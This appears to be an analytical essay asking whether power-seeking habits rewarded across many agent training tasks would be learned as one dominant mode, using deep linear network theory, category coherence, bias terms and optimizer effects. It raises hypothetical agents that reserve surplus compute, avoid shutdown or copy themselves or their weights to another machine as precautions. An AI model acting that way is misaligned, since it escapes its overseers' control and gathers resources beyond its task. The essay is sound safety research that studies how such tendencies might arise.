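# Whether behavior rewarded across many tasks forms a single dominant shared mode

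## What does it mean for a behavior to be a single mode?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, the network attempts a task, some measure scores the attempt, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After enough repetitions, the network can write text or software, or act as an agent, which carries out a long task by taking one action after another. AI safety researchers study whether such agents will come to seek power, which in practice covers two kinds of action. Option-preserving actions, such as avoiding shutdown or saving a backup, keep more future outcomes reachable. Resource-securing actions gain or protect things that are useful for many goals, such as money, computing power or access.

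An agent could keep its options open and secure resources because it has a goal and works out that money or continued operation would help. It could also do so without planning. These actions help with so many tasks that training may reward them repeatedly, until the network acquires a general tendency to do both early on, whatever the task. This second explanation depends on whether the network learns all those rewarded actions as one behavior or as many. The theory of deep linear networks, which are neural networks simple enough to solve by hand, makes this question exact by asking whether the behavior forms one strong statistical regularity in the training data, called a mode, or a different habit in each task.

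### The argument from repeated reinforcement

The alignment researcher Alex Turner sets out the argument in six premises. People will configure AI systems to be autonomous and reliable in order to get tasks done. That process strengthens and generalizes whatever behavior gets tasks done reliably. Many tasks involve seeking power. The system will complete those tasks by seeking power, and training will therefore repeatedly reinforce it for doing so. Finally, the reinforced circuits (the parts of the network that produce the behavior) will come to favor gaining power for the system's own sake and not only for the user's. Turner calls this last step likely in one version of the argument and is more cautious about it in another.

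In Turner's first example, an agent books a little more computing time than its experiment needs, in case something goes wrong. No single booking looks like a grab for power, and the pattern resembles a statistical bias more than a plan. In the dangerous variant, the agent copies itself to another machine, again as a precaution. Turner makes two predictions, which he admits are vague. Agents should be easier to steer toward seeking power than toward other goals. They should also seek power in situations unlike those in training, in ways that do not seem to belong to any larger scheme. He applies the same reasoning to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter. Many tasks reward pleasing a human rater, so training strengthens whatever pleases the rater. The argument should hold for anything that many tasks reward.

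Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make a similar claim in an earlier paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation, and a reward is the number that scores the outcome. Their rule of thumb is that, all else equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, which "could lead to the goal of acquiring resources being consistently reinforced". They list this among the spurious correlations that training can leave behind. They think a wider range of tasks would remove many of these correlations, but not all.

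According to one endnote, the correlation need not be perfect, because a policy might learn the goal along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where it does not bring reward. According to another, goals that bring reward in many training tasks will tend to be useful after training too, for roughly the same reasons.

In both versions, the step from "useful in many tasks" to "strengthened many times over" depends on an unstated premise. An agent might reserve spare computing time in one task, copy a file before editing it in a second, ask for a larger budget in a third and keep a login session open in a fourth. An observer would describe all four actions as securing options or resources. But the actions involve different commands and respond to different cues, and gradient descent changes weights regardless of how an observer would describe the behavior. If separate weights produce the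 four actions, then training has reinforced four habits once each, and the number of tasks doesn't make any of them stronger.

Turner and others have also proved theorems about power-seeking, but these concern which actions are optimal, not what a network learns during training. His two predictions don't show whether the behavior is a single mode either. Any flexible agent that copes with unpredictable work will keep some slack, much as people buy insurance, whether the slack comes from one general tendency or from many sensible rules of thumb. Telling these apart requires a definition of "one thing" based on the training data and the network rather than on the words an observer uses to describe the behavior.

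### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

The definition of a mode comes from work on how children acquire concepts. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that learns which features belong to which living things. An input vector x identifies an item. A first weight matrix, W₁, maps x to activity in a hidden layer, and a second, W₂, maps that activity to a prediction of the item's features, so the prediction is W₂W₁x. Each layer is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds, so the two layers together can compute only what a single matrix could, and the network is interesting because of how it learns.

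Gradient descent adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual features. When each adjustment is small, the network processes many examples before its weights change much, so learning depends almost entirely on averages over the data. If the inputs are also uncorrelated with one another, the only average that matters is the input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each input feature goes with each desired output feature, averaged over the training data.

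Saxe and colleagues illustrate it with four items and seven features. Apart from a constant factor, the table looks like this:

| Feature | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature common to all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

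A standard operation called singular value decomposition rewrites any such table as a sum of simpler ones:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a mode. It pairs an input pattern v, which places each item on a scale, with an output pattern u, which gives the features that vary along that scale. Every pattern has length one, and the patterns of different modes are at right angles to each other. The number s in front, called the singular value, is the mode's strength.

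The table above contains four modes. A mode is strong when it covers many items and many features at once. The strongest mode gives all four items equal weight and pairs them mainly with the feature they share; its singular value is √7, about 2.65. The second separates the two animals from the two plants by moving and having roots; its singular value is √3, about 1.73. The other two each have singular value 1. One separates canary from salmon by flying and swimming, and the other separates oak from rose by bark and petals. The squared singular values, 7, 3, 1 and 1, add up to 12, the number of ones in the table. The strongest mode therefore accounts for seven twelfths of the table, and each of the two weakest accounts for one twelfth.

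The network is never given the word "animal". The animal-plant mode arises because the canary and the salmon share the feature for moving, and the oak and the rose share the feature for roots. If the data recorded bird movement and fish movement as two unrelated features, the mode's singular value would drop only from 1.73 to about 1.56, because the plants would still share the roots feature. If tree roots and flower roots were also recorded separately, it would drop to 1.41. The modes that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose would then have the same strength, so the division into animals and plants would no longer stand out.

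### Why strong modes come first

The strength of a mode determines when the network learns it. Suppose training starts from very small random weights. Saxe and colleagues show that the network's overall input-output map then has nearly the same patterns as the table, each with a strength a that starts near zero and climbs toward s. A mode has to pass through both layers. If its strength is c in the first and d in the second, then a = c × d. Gradient descent increases c in proportion to d times the remaining gap, s − a, and increases d in proportion to c times the same gap. When c and d are about equal, as they are after a small start, this gives

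τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that grows as the learning rate shrinks. Growth depends both on how much of the mode the network already has and on how much is still missing. A mode with almost no strength hardly grows at all. Then it takes off, and it levels out as it nears s. The full curve is S-shaped:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

with a₀ as the initial strength. The time a mode takes to rise from a small value ε to within ε of its final strength is approximately

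t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

a result that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) first derived in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. The logarithm changes slowly, so learning time is close to inversely proportional to strength.

With ε = 0.0001, the starting strength in the simulations of the animal example, and the table's values as printed, the formula gives a learning time of about 3.8τ for the broadest mode and about 9.2τ for the canary-salmon mode. At about 1.9τ, when the broadest mode has reached half its final strength, the canary-salmon mode has reached less than 0.5% of its own.

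A shallow network, with a single matrix between input and output, follows the equation τ db/dt = s − b. Growth no longer scales with how much of the mode is already present, and every mode covers the same fraction of its distance in the same time. The learning time becomes τ ln(s/ε), or 10.2τ for the broadest mode and 9.2τ for the canary-salmon mode. The stronger mode finishes slightly later because it has further to go before it is within the fixed margin ε.

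This contrast matters for the argument from repeated reinforcement, because more examples of a pattern don't by themselves make a network learn it first. In the shallow network, more examples push the weights harder, but the weights also have proportionally further to move, so the two effects cancel. In the two-layer network, strong modes are learned first because the layers' weights are multiplied together and start small.

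Learning broad modes early also produces characteristic errors. In the animal example, the network learns what animals have in common before it learns to separate birds from fish. At about 3.5τ, by the formula above, its score for "can fly" is 0.53 for the canary and 0.43 for the salmon, although the correct values are 1 and 0. The salmon's score then falls back to zero as the network learns the weaker mode. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

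The exceptions that Ngo and colleagues mention would correspond to weaker modes, learned later, that cancel a broad tendency in tasks where it isn't rewarded. So an agent with a strong shared mode for keeping reserves would hold reserves for a time even in tasks that penalize them.

With enough hidden units and training, a network learns every mode at full strength and reproduces the whole table, regardless of the order in which it learned them. The order affects the final result if training stops early or the network has too few hidden units. A network with fewer hidden units than modes ends up keeping the strongest modes and dropping the rest, an older result that Saxe and colleagues restate in their 2013 paper.

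### How far the picture extends

These formulas describe a very simple network, and much recent theoretical work examines which results depend on that simplicity. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives a more detailed account of the sequence, in which the patterns settle while their strengths are still tiny, and the strengths then rise one after another, with a long plateau before each rise. Practical training uses small random batches of data, which makes each step noisy. In the simulations of *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), a six-layer network trained with such noise still learned its modes in stages, but each stage took longer.

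Nonlinear networks, which include all language models, often show something similar. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* extends the account to convolutional networks and to networks with attention, the mechanism at the core of language models. These networks first learn solutions that need few hidden units, whether neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a review by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), describes the preference for a few strong components as a consistent lesson of linear models, and notes that greater depth and smaller initial weights both strengthen it. The review adds that there is no unified theory of the nonlinear case. In the 2013 paper, a network with a curved activation function followed the linear prediction closely on one task, but the paper cautioned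 that this was "likely to be problem dependent".

The blank start is the most problematic assumption for agents. Saxe and colleagues state that their solutions do not apply when a network already holds substantial knowledge, and developers usually build agents by further training a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that this further training, known as fine-tuning, runs close to a regime in which the network's internal features barely change. In that regime, the speed of learning depends mainly on the features the model already has, and errors shrink exponentially, somewhat as they do in the shallow network. The learning-time formula is therefore a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs to pick up a habit, but it is still useful for stating the assumptions that the argument from repeated reinforcement requires.

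### From features of animals to features of actions

For behavior, the columns of the table stand for situations and the rows for features of actions. One column might be debugging a program, another negotiating a purchase, and a third running an experiment. A row might be "makes a copy before changing anything" or "asks for more than the task needs". Each entry records how strongly training favors that feature in that situation. The analogy is loose in that the animal network receives the correct features for every item, whereas an agent that learns from reward has to try an action before reward can favor it. The entries therefore depend partly on what the policy already does.

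There are two hypotheses. Under the first, the table contains a large mode that pairs many situations with the same option-preserving and resource-securing features. Each new task that rewards an action with these features adds to the same singular value, and a deep network that starts from small weights learns the behavior early and as a unit. Under the second, each situation rewards its own action, with its own commands and cues, and training produces unrelated habits that have only the observer's label in common.

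Suppose there are four tasks. If all four reward the same action feature and nothing else, the table is a single row of ones and has one mode, of strength 2. If each rewards a different action, the table has four rows with a single one in each, and all four singular values equal 1. Adding a fifth row of ones for an observer's description, such as "secured a resource", would make the behavior look uniform but contribute no gradient, because that description is not one of the network's outputs.

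Training performance cannot distinguish between the hypotheses. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) analyzed a slightly richer model, a linear network with gates that open different pathways for different inputs. Their test case has several input domains and several output domains, and each pairing of an input domain with an output domain counts as a task. The network can reach zero training error either through one pathway shared by all the tasks or through a separate pathway for each. Weights that serve many tasks learn faster because they receive updates from all of them, so when both kinds of pathway are available, the most widely shared one tends to learn the tasks first.

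This is the best theoretical support for the one-mode hypothesis, since it makes sharing the default outcome, but only where sharing is possible. In the theoretical analysis, every task applied the same mapping from input to output, so a common solution existed. Tasks that reward keeping a file, a budget and a login session may have no such solution.

### Existence, dominance and carry-over

Talk of a "general tendency" can refer to three different properties, and evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

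The weakest claim is that a shared mode exists, meaning that some mode draws on many tasks. This is very easy to satisfy. When four tasks have four different actions, all singular values are equal, so the decomposition is not unique. The modes can be the four separate habits, or a set in which the first mode weights all four tasks equally and pairs them with a blend of all four actions. A shared mode can therefore exist mathematically even when the tasks have nothing in common. It gains no speed from being shared, since its strength is 1, like that of the others.

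To dominate, a mode must also have a singular value well above the others, so that the network learns it first. In the animal table, the mode common to all items is only about one and a half times as strong as the next. Whether a mode dominates depends on everything else in the data. Resources are useful across an agent's tasks, but nearly all of those tasks also reward reading the instructions, using tools in the right format and checking the result. These regularities form shared modes too, and probably stronger ones. A shared mode for securing resources could therefore exist but rank far below others in strength. If it is weak enough relative to the noise, the network does not learn it at all. Saxe and colleagues express this threshold through a quantity called category coherence.

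A large singular value does not guarantee that a behavior will carry over to tasks outside the training data. In the animal example, each item has its own input unit. A fifth item would use a unit whose weights had never been trained, so the network would predict almost nothing about it, however dominant the common mode. A behavior carries over only if the new task resembles the old ones in the features the network uses. If it does, even a weak mode that the network learned late can shape behavior in the new task.

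The routing experiments on pathways show that networks can succeed on the tasks they were trained on without carrying that success over to new ones. The networks trained on only some of the possible pairings of input and output. With small initial weights, they also handled the unseen pairings, provided that training had covered roughly 40 percent of all pairings. With large initial weights, they did equally well on the trained pairings but failed on the rest, because each input domain had kept its own internal representation. The same pattern held for tasks built from two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, in sets of up to 10,000 tasks.

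Carry-over also comes in degrees. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) show how to measure it inside a network in *How are linear representations learned?* They train a network on objects that vary in shape and color, and test whether the difference between a square and a circle corresponds to the same direction in the network's internal activity when the objects are red as when they are blue. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For behavior, shape would stand for whether the agent secures a resource, and color for which task it is doing.

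Their result for a two-layer linear network turns on a ratio, ν, between the part of the data in which the effect of shape depends on color and the part in which it does not. With one such ratio for the inputs and one for the targets, the alignment at the end of training is

α = (1 − √(ν_input × ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input × ν_target))

If both ratios are one quarter, α is 0.6. If either is zero, α is 1, so perfectly consistent targets can make up for inputs that differ between contexts. As α rises, a classifier that learns shape only from red objects makes fewer mistakes on blue ones. Real networks tend to have an alignment below 1. In an image-recognition network that Yang and colleagues trained, the alignment rose and fell during training and leveled off well below 1, so the direction for shape in one color only partly predicted the direction in the other.

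## How alike must the tasks be for one mode to dominate?

According to the argument from repeated reinforcement, the more tasks reward securing something, the stronger the tendency to do so should become. In a deep linear network, the effect of the number of tasks depends on how similar the rewarded outputs are. A small invented example combines both quantities in one formula.

### One precaution per task

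Suppose a network has N equally frequent tasks to learn. Each task has its own input pattern, and these patterns have the same length and are at right angles to each other. The correct output for task i has two parts:

yᵢ = b hᵢ + a gᵢ

The unit vector hᵢ stands for the work particular to task i and is at right angles to the work vectors of all other tasks. The unit vector gᵢ stands for a precaution that training rewards in that task, such as copying a file or reserving computing time, and is at right angles to every work vector. Training favors the work with strength b and the precaution with strength a.

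The tasks can have only their precautions in common. The cosine of the angle between any two tasks' precautions is ρ. Every task rewards the same action if ρ is 1, while the precautions share only the name an observer gives them if ρ is 0.

Because the inputs are at right angles, the input-output correlation matrix is, apart from a constant factor, a table with the N outputs as its columns. This table's squared singular values are the eigenvalues of a second table, which lists the dot product of every pair of columns. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a table stretches a pattern whose direction it leaves unchanged. The dot product of a column with itself is a² + b². The dot product of two different columns is a²ρ, since only the precautions overlap.

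Consider the pattern that weights all tasks equally. Each row of the second table then contributes one entry of a² + b² and N − 1 entries of a²ρ, and these add up. For a pattern whose weights sum to zero, such as a contrast between two tasks, most of the overlap cancels and a² + b² − a²ρ remains. The squared singular values are therefore proportional to

shared mode: a²(1 − ρ + Nρ) + b²

every other mode: a²(1 − ρ) + b²

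The shared mode leads the other N − 1 modes by Nρa², the product of the number of tasks (N), their agreement (ρ) and the square of the precaution's strength (a). A large value of one factor can make up for small values of the others, but the lead disappears if any factor is zero.

The following table uses 100 tasks with a = 0.2 and b = 1, which makes the precaution a minor part of each task. The last column gives the precautions' share of the shared mode's output pattern, measured by squared length.

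| Cosine ρ between precautions | Singular value of shared mode relative to the others | Precautions' share of the shared mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 67% |
| 1 | 2.24 | 80% |

Every row has the same number of tasks, with the same frequency and the same reward for precaution, for a total of 100 rewarded precautions. In the top row no mode stands out, and the network learns each precaution together with the work of its task. In the bottom row it learns the shared mode in a little under half the time it needs for the other modes, because learning time is close to inversely proportional to a mode's strength. The difference between the rows comes entirely from how alike the precautions are as outputs.

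The last column matters for what the network learns. The shared mode weights all tasks equally, so its output pattern is the sum of all 100 outputs, including 100 unrelated pieces of work. At ρ = 0.1, those pieces make up 70 percent of the pattern. A network that had learned only this mode would take an averaged precaution in every task while also doing a little of the work from every other task.

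Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, prove that this kind of mixing is hard to avoid. They study a family of datasets in which each input combines reusable features, such as size, shape and color, with a marker unique to that example, and each output combines the same two kinds of component. In a dense network, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the strongest mode always links both kinds of input to both kinds of output. Only a network split into two modules, one of which handles just the reusable features, learns the reusable part without mixing in the unique part.

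They then tested the idea on images of three handwritten digits side by side. The networks had to name each digit and also identify the whole number from 0 to 999. Both kinds of network fit the training images, but only the split one named the digits in new images with almost no error. A precaution that a dense network learns through a shared mode is likely to be entangled with the training tasks in the same way, so it would probably carry over less well than the singular value alone suggests.

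### Many tasks, or a few families

The formula multiplies ρ by the number of tasks, N, which is the strongest support for the argument from repeated reinforcement. With the same a and b, the shared mode is twice as strong as the others when ρ = 78/(N + 3). The required cosine is 0.76 for 100 tasks, 0.08 for 1,000 and less than 0.01 for 10,000. With fewer than 75 tasks, even identical precautions wouldn't make the shared mode twice as strong. Developers train agents on very large collections of tasks, so a modest overlap between precautions could be enough, provided it extends across all the tasks.

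That proviso is easy to miss because the example makes every pair of tasks equally similar. Theorists often make this simplification. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi--Task Learning* (2026), for instance, each task combines a vector shared by all tasks with one of its own, and a single number between 0 and 1 describes how similar the tasks are. Real tasks are more likely to fall into groups of similar tasks.

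Suppose the 100 tasks fall into five families of 20, such as programming, purchasing and running experiments. The precautions have a cosine of 0.8 within a family and 0 across families, so the average over all pairs is about 0.15. If every pair had that average cosine, there would be one shared mode 1.26 times as strong as the rest. With families, five modes are equally strong and stronger than all others, one for each family's own precaution, and no general mode leads. We therefore need the whole pattern of similarities, not just the average, to tell whether a general tendency dominates.

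The general mode can even be weaker than the mode that separates families of tasks. If one family rewards hoarding money and another rewards spending it quickly to gain access, the two precautions point in partly opposite directions. They partly cancel in the overall average, while the contrast between the families gets stronger. Saxe and colleagues describe the same effect in their theory of concepts. The broadest category usually has the largest singular value, but a middle level can have a larger one if its categories differ sharply enough from each other. They suggest this may be why people are quicker to name something a bird than an animal.

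### Standing out from noise

The example so far has no noise. In real training, chance strongly influences which features of an action occur in a rewarded attempt, and a weak regularity may be indistinguishable from coincidence. Saxe and colleagues derived a measure for this problem, called category coherence.

They consider a table with Nₒ items and N_f features. Hidden in it is a cluster of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f features. Within the cluster each of those features is present with probability p, and elsewhere features are present with a lower probability q. The signal-to-noise ratio is

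SNR = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

and the coherence of the cluster is

C = SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the cluster. It can still fit individual entries of the table, but none of its modes lines up with the cluster. As C rises above 1, the match between mode and cluster steadily improves.

For an agent, the items are situations and the features are features of actions. Take 1,000 situations and 1,600 action features, the dimensions that Saxe and colleagues use in their own illustration. The square root in the formula is then about 1,265. Suppose that outside the cluster training favors a given feature 10 percent of the time. If it favors the feature 40 percent of the time inside the cluster, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1. If it favors it 70 percent of the time, the ratio is 4. The number of situations the behavior must cover to pass the threshold depends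 heavily on how many features its instances share:

| Features shared within the cluster | Situations needed at SNR = 1 | Situations needed at SNR = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,265 (more than exist) | 317 |
| 40 | 32 | 8 |

The formula multiplies the number of shared features by the number of situations. If instances of a behavior share 40 features, each situation provides 40 pieces of evidence that they belong together, compared with a single noisy observation if they share only one. Saxe and colleagues call the threshold "strikingly permissive" and point out that a cluster of 40 items and 40 features passes it at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. That cluster has a coherence of 1.26, but a behavior that shared only one feature across 40 situations would have a coherence of 0.03.

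Dogs form a coherent category because they share many features, whereas blue things share only their color. Securing resources could resemble either case. Copying a file, asking for a larger budget and keeping a login session open might have nothing in common except that each comes before the main work, which would make them like the blue things. But an agent might also follow a recognizable routine each time, in which it lists what the task requires, checks the limits, asks for a margin and notes where the reserve is. That routine could supply many shared features, and a fairly small number of tasks would then be enough for one mode to dominate.

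A single feature can also be enough if it is very rare outside the cluster. If the background rate is 1 percent instead of 10, and the rate inside the cluster is still 40 percent, the signal-to-noise ratio rises to about 15 and the one-feature behavior needs only 83 situations. This favors distinctive actions, such as an agent copying its own weights to another machine, over ordinary thrift. The formula comes from random matrix theory, which describes large tables and broad patterns in them, so its figures for a cluster one feature wide are rough.

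### Behavior that is wanted everywhere

Category coherence compares a cluster with its surroundings. If training rewards a behavior in every situation, the cluster has no surroundings, and the network can learn the behavior more simply, as a constant.

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks often first learn the optimal constant solution, which is the best output a network can give if it ignores its input. When the network minimizes squared error, that output is the average of all the correct outputs. These networks begin to give different outputs for different inputs only later.

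In many networks, the cause is the bias term, an adjustable number that a unit adds to its activity regardless of the input. The bias acts like an extra input that is always on, so every training example updates it, whereas the weights for a particular input change only when that input appears. The bias therefore strengthens whichever mode treats all inputs alike. Rubruck and colleagues prove that the constant mode has the largest singular value if the examples are positively related to one another and each is equally similar to the rest overall. This holds even when the bias starts at zero, because the speedup comes from the network's ability to change the bias, not from the bias's size.

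If each task has an input unit that is 1 when the task is present and 0 otherwise, adding a bias to the first layer multiplies the shared mode's squared singular value by N + 1 and leaves the others unchanged. With 100 tasks, the shared mode becomes about ten times as strong as any other, even when ρ is 0.

With a bias term, a shared mode dominates whether or not the precautions are alike, as the one-mode hypothesis predicts. Through this mode, the network first learns a constant, the average output. When ρ is 0, the precautions are unrelated, so each of the 100 appears in the average at one hundredth of its full strength, and together they have a length of 0.02. When ρ is 1, the average contains the common precaution at its full strength of 0.2. Whether the constant includes a usable habit of securing things therefore depends on how similar the precautions are.

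Rubruck and colleagues observed the constant phase in several kinds of learner. Their main task had eight items whose labels formed a hierarchy, with some labels applying to many items and others to only one. Linear networks with bias terms started out giving nearly the same response to every input, close to the average, but linear networks without bias terms did not. Image-recognition networks that saw handwritten digits also started out this way. Human volunteers, who spent three days learning which pictures of plants went with which planets, showed a similar early bias toward the most widely applicable labels.

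Image-recognition networks without bias terms did show an early constant phase, however. Many pixels have similar values whatever the digit, and this common part of the input acts as a bias. When the experimenters moved each digit to a separate area of a larger image, so that the inputs no longer overlapped, the constant phase disappeared. A language-model agent's inputs usually overlap a great deal, since the same instructions, tool descriptions and formatting recur from task to task. A constant phase is therefore plausible for agents too, whatever the details of their architecture.

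Language models learn something comparable during their original training. A model that ignored the preceding text could do no better than predict each token (a word or piece of a word) according to its overall frequency. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that trained models in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families all encode these frequencies along a single internal direction. In saved copies of the Pythia models from different stages of training, the direction is absent at the start and appears within a few thousand steps.

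The constant need not be an exact average. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) describes a small language model whose output layer has a bias, so its average predictions should match token frequencies once training settles. When trained with a common setting of the Adam optimizer, the model typically predicted rare tokens at about one fifteenth of their true frequency. Changing one setting, which controls how long past gradients affect Adam's updates, removed nearly all of the discrepancy. By analogy, an agent's constant might underrepresent an action that is right only occasionally, for reasons unrelated to the action's usefulness.

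A constant also affects more inputs than other modes do, because a bias applies to every input, including ones whose own weights are untrained. Kang and colleagues, whose work Rubruck and colleagues build on, found that networks fall back on the constant solution when they meet inputs unlike those in training. If training rewarded much the same precaution in nearly every task, an agent in an unfamiliar situation might take that precaution by default, regardless of what is at stake.

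### Larger modes in the same data

A mode that passes the coherence threshold can be distinguished from noise, but it must still compete with the modes for language, tool format and competence, which almost every task rewards.

Another variation on the 100 tasks illustrates this competition. It has no bias term, and all 100 tasks require the same output format, with strength 0.5. Only 50 of them reward a precaution, which is identical in all 50 and has strength 0.2 as before. The strongest mode now has a relative singular value of 5.2 and consists mostly of the format. The mode that separates the tasks with a precaution from those without has a value of 1.4, and the modes for individual tasks have a value of 1. The precaution therefore has its own mode, but the format mode is almost four times as strong and the network learns it much earlier.

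The format mode includes some of the precaution because half the tasks reward it. When the network has learned only the format mode, it takes the precaution at about half strength in all 100 tasks, including the 50 where training never rewarded it. The second mode later strengthens the precaution in the tasks that reward it and removes it from the rest.

If all 100 tasks reward the precaution, format and precaution vary together perfectly, so they merge into one mode with a value of about 5.5, of which the precaution makes up 13 percent. The network then learns the precaution very early because it shares a mode with the format, so early learning would be poor evidence that a tendency to secure resources was a strong regularity on its own. Separating the two would require tasks that call for the format but not the precaution.

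A defender of the one-mode hypothesis could reply that regularities the network has already learned no longer compete, because their modes leave no error to correct. By the time developers train a language model as an agent, it already writes fluently and can often follow a format. A habit of securing resources therefore competes only with what remains to be learned, and the largest competitor is probably competence at the tasks themselves. General habits such as checking results and recovering from errors help in most tasks and are the main reason for the training. A habit of securing resources would have to be more uniform or more strongly rewarded than these to come first. No one has measured these singular values for a large agent's training data, so their order is a matter of judgment.

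### Where real training departs from the theory

The formulas assume a linear network, squared error, orthogonal inputs and small initial weights. Training a language model as an agent violates all four assumptions.

Squared error is probably the least important of the four for the qualitative picture. Language models normally learn to predict text under a different measure, which penalizes assigning a low probability to the correct token. Rubruck and colleagues found that the constant solution is learned early under other measures of error too. But the exact learning times no longer apply, and learning from reward differs even more from learning under squared error.

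When inputs overlap, the equations for separate modes remain exact only if the patterns that describe similarity between inputs also describe similarity between outputs. A bias term preserves this property in the hierarchical task, but real prompts generally won't have it, and then the modes interact while the network learns them. As the digit experiment showed, overlap tends to help whatever is common to all tasks. It can also bring together tasks that look alike but call for different actions.

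The effect of nonlinearity is now better understood, at least for small networks. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given input, and behaves linearly while on. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues used this fact in *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) to match ReLU networks to linear networks with gates. They studied a task in which the network had to give an item's properties in several contexts. Some properties were the same in every context, and others applied in only one.

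The matching linear network had one pathway that was active in every context and learned the average response. With C contexts, it also had C other pathways, each active in all contexts but one, which learned what the average left out. In the three-context case, no hidden unit was specific to a single context. A network with a dedicated pathway for each context could have solved the task but would have learned more slowly. The reuse of units increased as the number of contexts rose from three to four and five, and it persisted with a second hidden layer.

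As in the linear theory, the network in this setting still learns the average early, and shared pathways still learn faster. But the result also weakens the link between a shared pathway and a shared behavior. The context pathways produced some wrong outputs, which other pathways canceled, so much of the sharing was invisible in the finished behavior. The method gives insight only when a few pathways are enough to describe the network. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that with many pathways, the linear network becomes as hard to interpret as the original.

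Nonlinearity has a second consequence, which may be the most important for agents. In the cosine example, unrelated outputs rule out a leading mode if there is no bias term, but a network with gates can share an internal step even when the outputs have nothing in common. Saxe and colleagues studied routing networks with separate output units for each output domain, so the outputs for two domains never overlapped. In their image experiments, they also transformed the outputs differently in each domain. The networks still developed a common internal representation, which each domain's last layer translated into its own outputs. An agent could similarly have one internal signal for "secure this first" that leads to a file copy in one task and a budget request in another. The relevant cosine would then be between internal signals, not commands.

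The experimenters set those networks' gates by hand, however, so each network always had the right translation switched on. An agent has to learn which command counts as securing something in each task. A pretrained language model might learn this more easily, because it was trained on a lot of text about backups, savings and insurance and may already represent them as related.

The assumption of small initial weights matters most here. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a diagonal linear network that learns one task and then continues on another. In such a network, each input feature has its own chain of weights and features do not mix. Depending on the scale of the initial weights, further training falls into one of four regimes. The network may reuse the features it already has without refining them, learn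 a small set of useful features regardless of what it learned before, do both, or do neither.

The regime that combines reuse with refinement works best when the new task relies on a subset of the old features, and smaller initial weights in the earlier layers make this regime more likely. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings affected how well image-recognition networks and small transformers (the type of network behind language models) performed on new data. The table of rewarded outputs therefore no longer determines by itself whether one mode dominates. The same set of agent tasks could strengthen an existing feature for securing resources in one model and leave it almost unchanged in another.

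The theory also assumes that the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, is plain gradient descent. Developers have recently adopted a different optimizer, Muon, for some language models, including DeepSeek-V4. Muon rescales each update so that all the modes in it have the same size, which removes the advantage of strong modes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a simplified version makes all modes in a two-layer linear network grow at the same speed. Weak modes then finish first because they have less far to go. With 100 identical precautions and no bias, the shared mode would take about one and a half times as long to finish as the others, whereas under gradient descent it takes less than half as long.

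Changing the optimizer affects what networks learn as well as when they learn it. Dragutinović and colleagues repeated the routing task with seven input and seven output domains, training on 14 of the 49 possible pairings. Ordinary gradient descent with random batches produced a network that also handled the 35 unseen pairings. The simplified Muon fit the trained pairings equally well but failed on the others, because it had memorized each pairing separately. With such an optimizer, a network rewarded for a hundred different precautions could learn each one as a separate habit, even if a common solution existed.

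Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, argue that the noise from small random batches partly reverses this. When the noise is large compared with the gradient, Muon's rescaling averages out, and the typical update becomes roughly proportional to the gradient again. The network then learns strong modes first, although the delays between modes are less pronounced in a two-layer network than under gradient descent, and they increase with depth. In experiments with image and language models, they found that smaller batches led to simpler internal representations. But in the routing task, Dragutinović and colleagues' network memorized the pairings even though they also used random batches, so some noise is not always enough. Whether a model trained with Muon favors shared modes may therefore depend on its batch size and depth as much as on how alike its tasks are.

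## Do different tasks reward the same action when they reward keeping options open?

In a deep linear network, a shared mode dominates if the outputs that training rewards are similar, or if the network can convert them into a similar form. Whether this holds for keeping options open depends partly on the tasks' environments. Several theorems show that within one environment, most goals favor the choice that leaves more outcomes reachable. These theorems are the best formal reason to expect different tasks to reward the same choice. But they concern outcomes, while a network learns to produce moves, commands and words, which may differ between tasks even when the favored outcomes are alike.

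### Power as an average over goals

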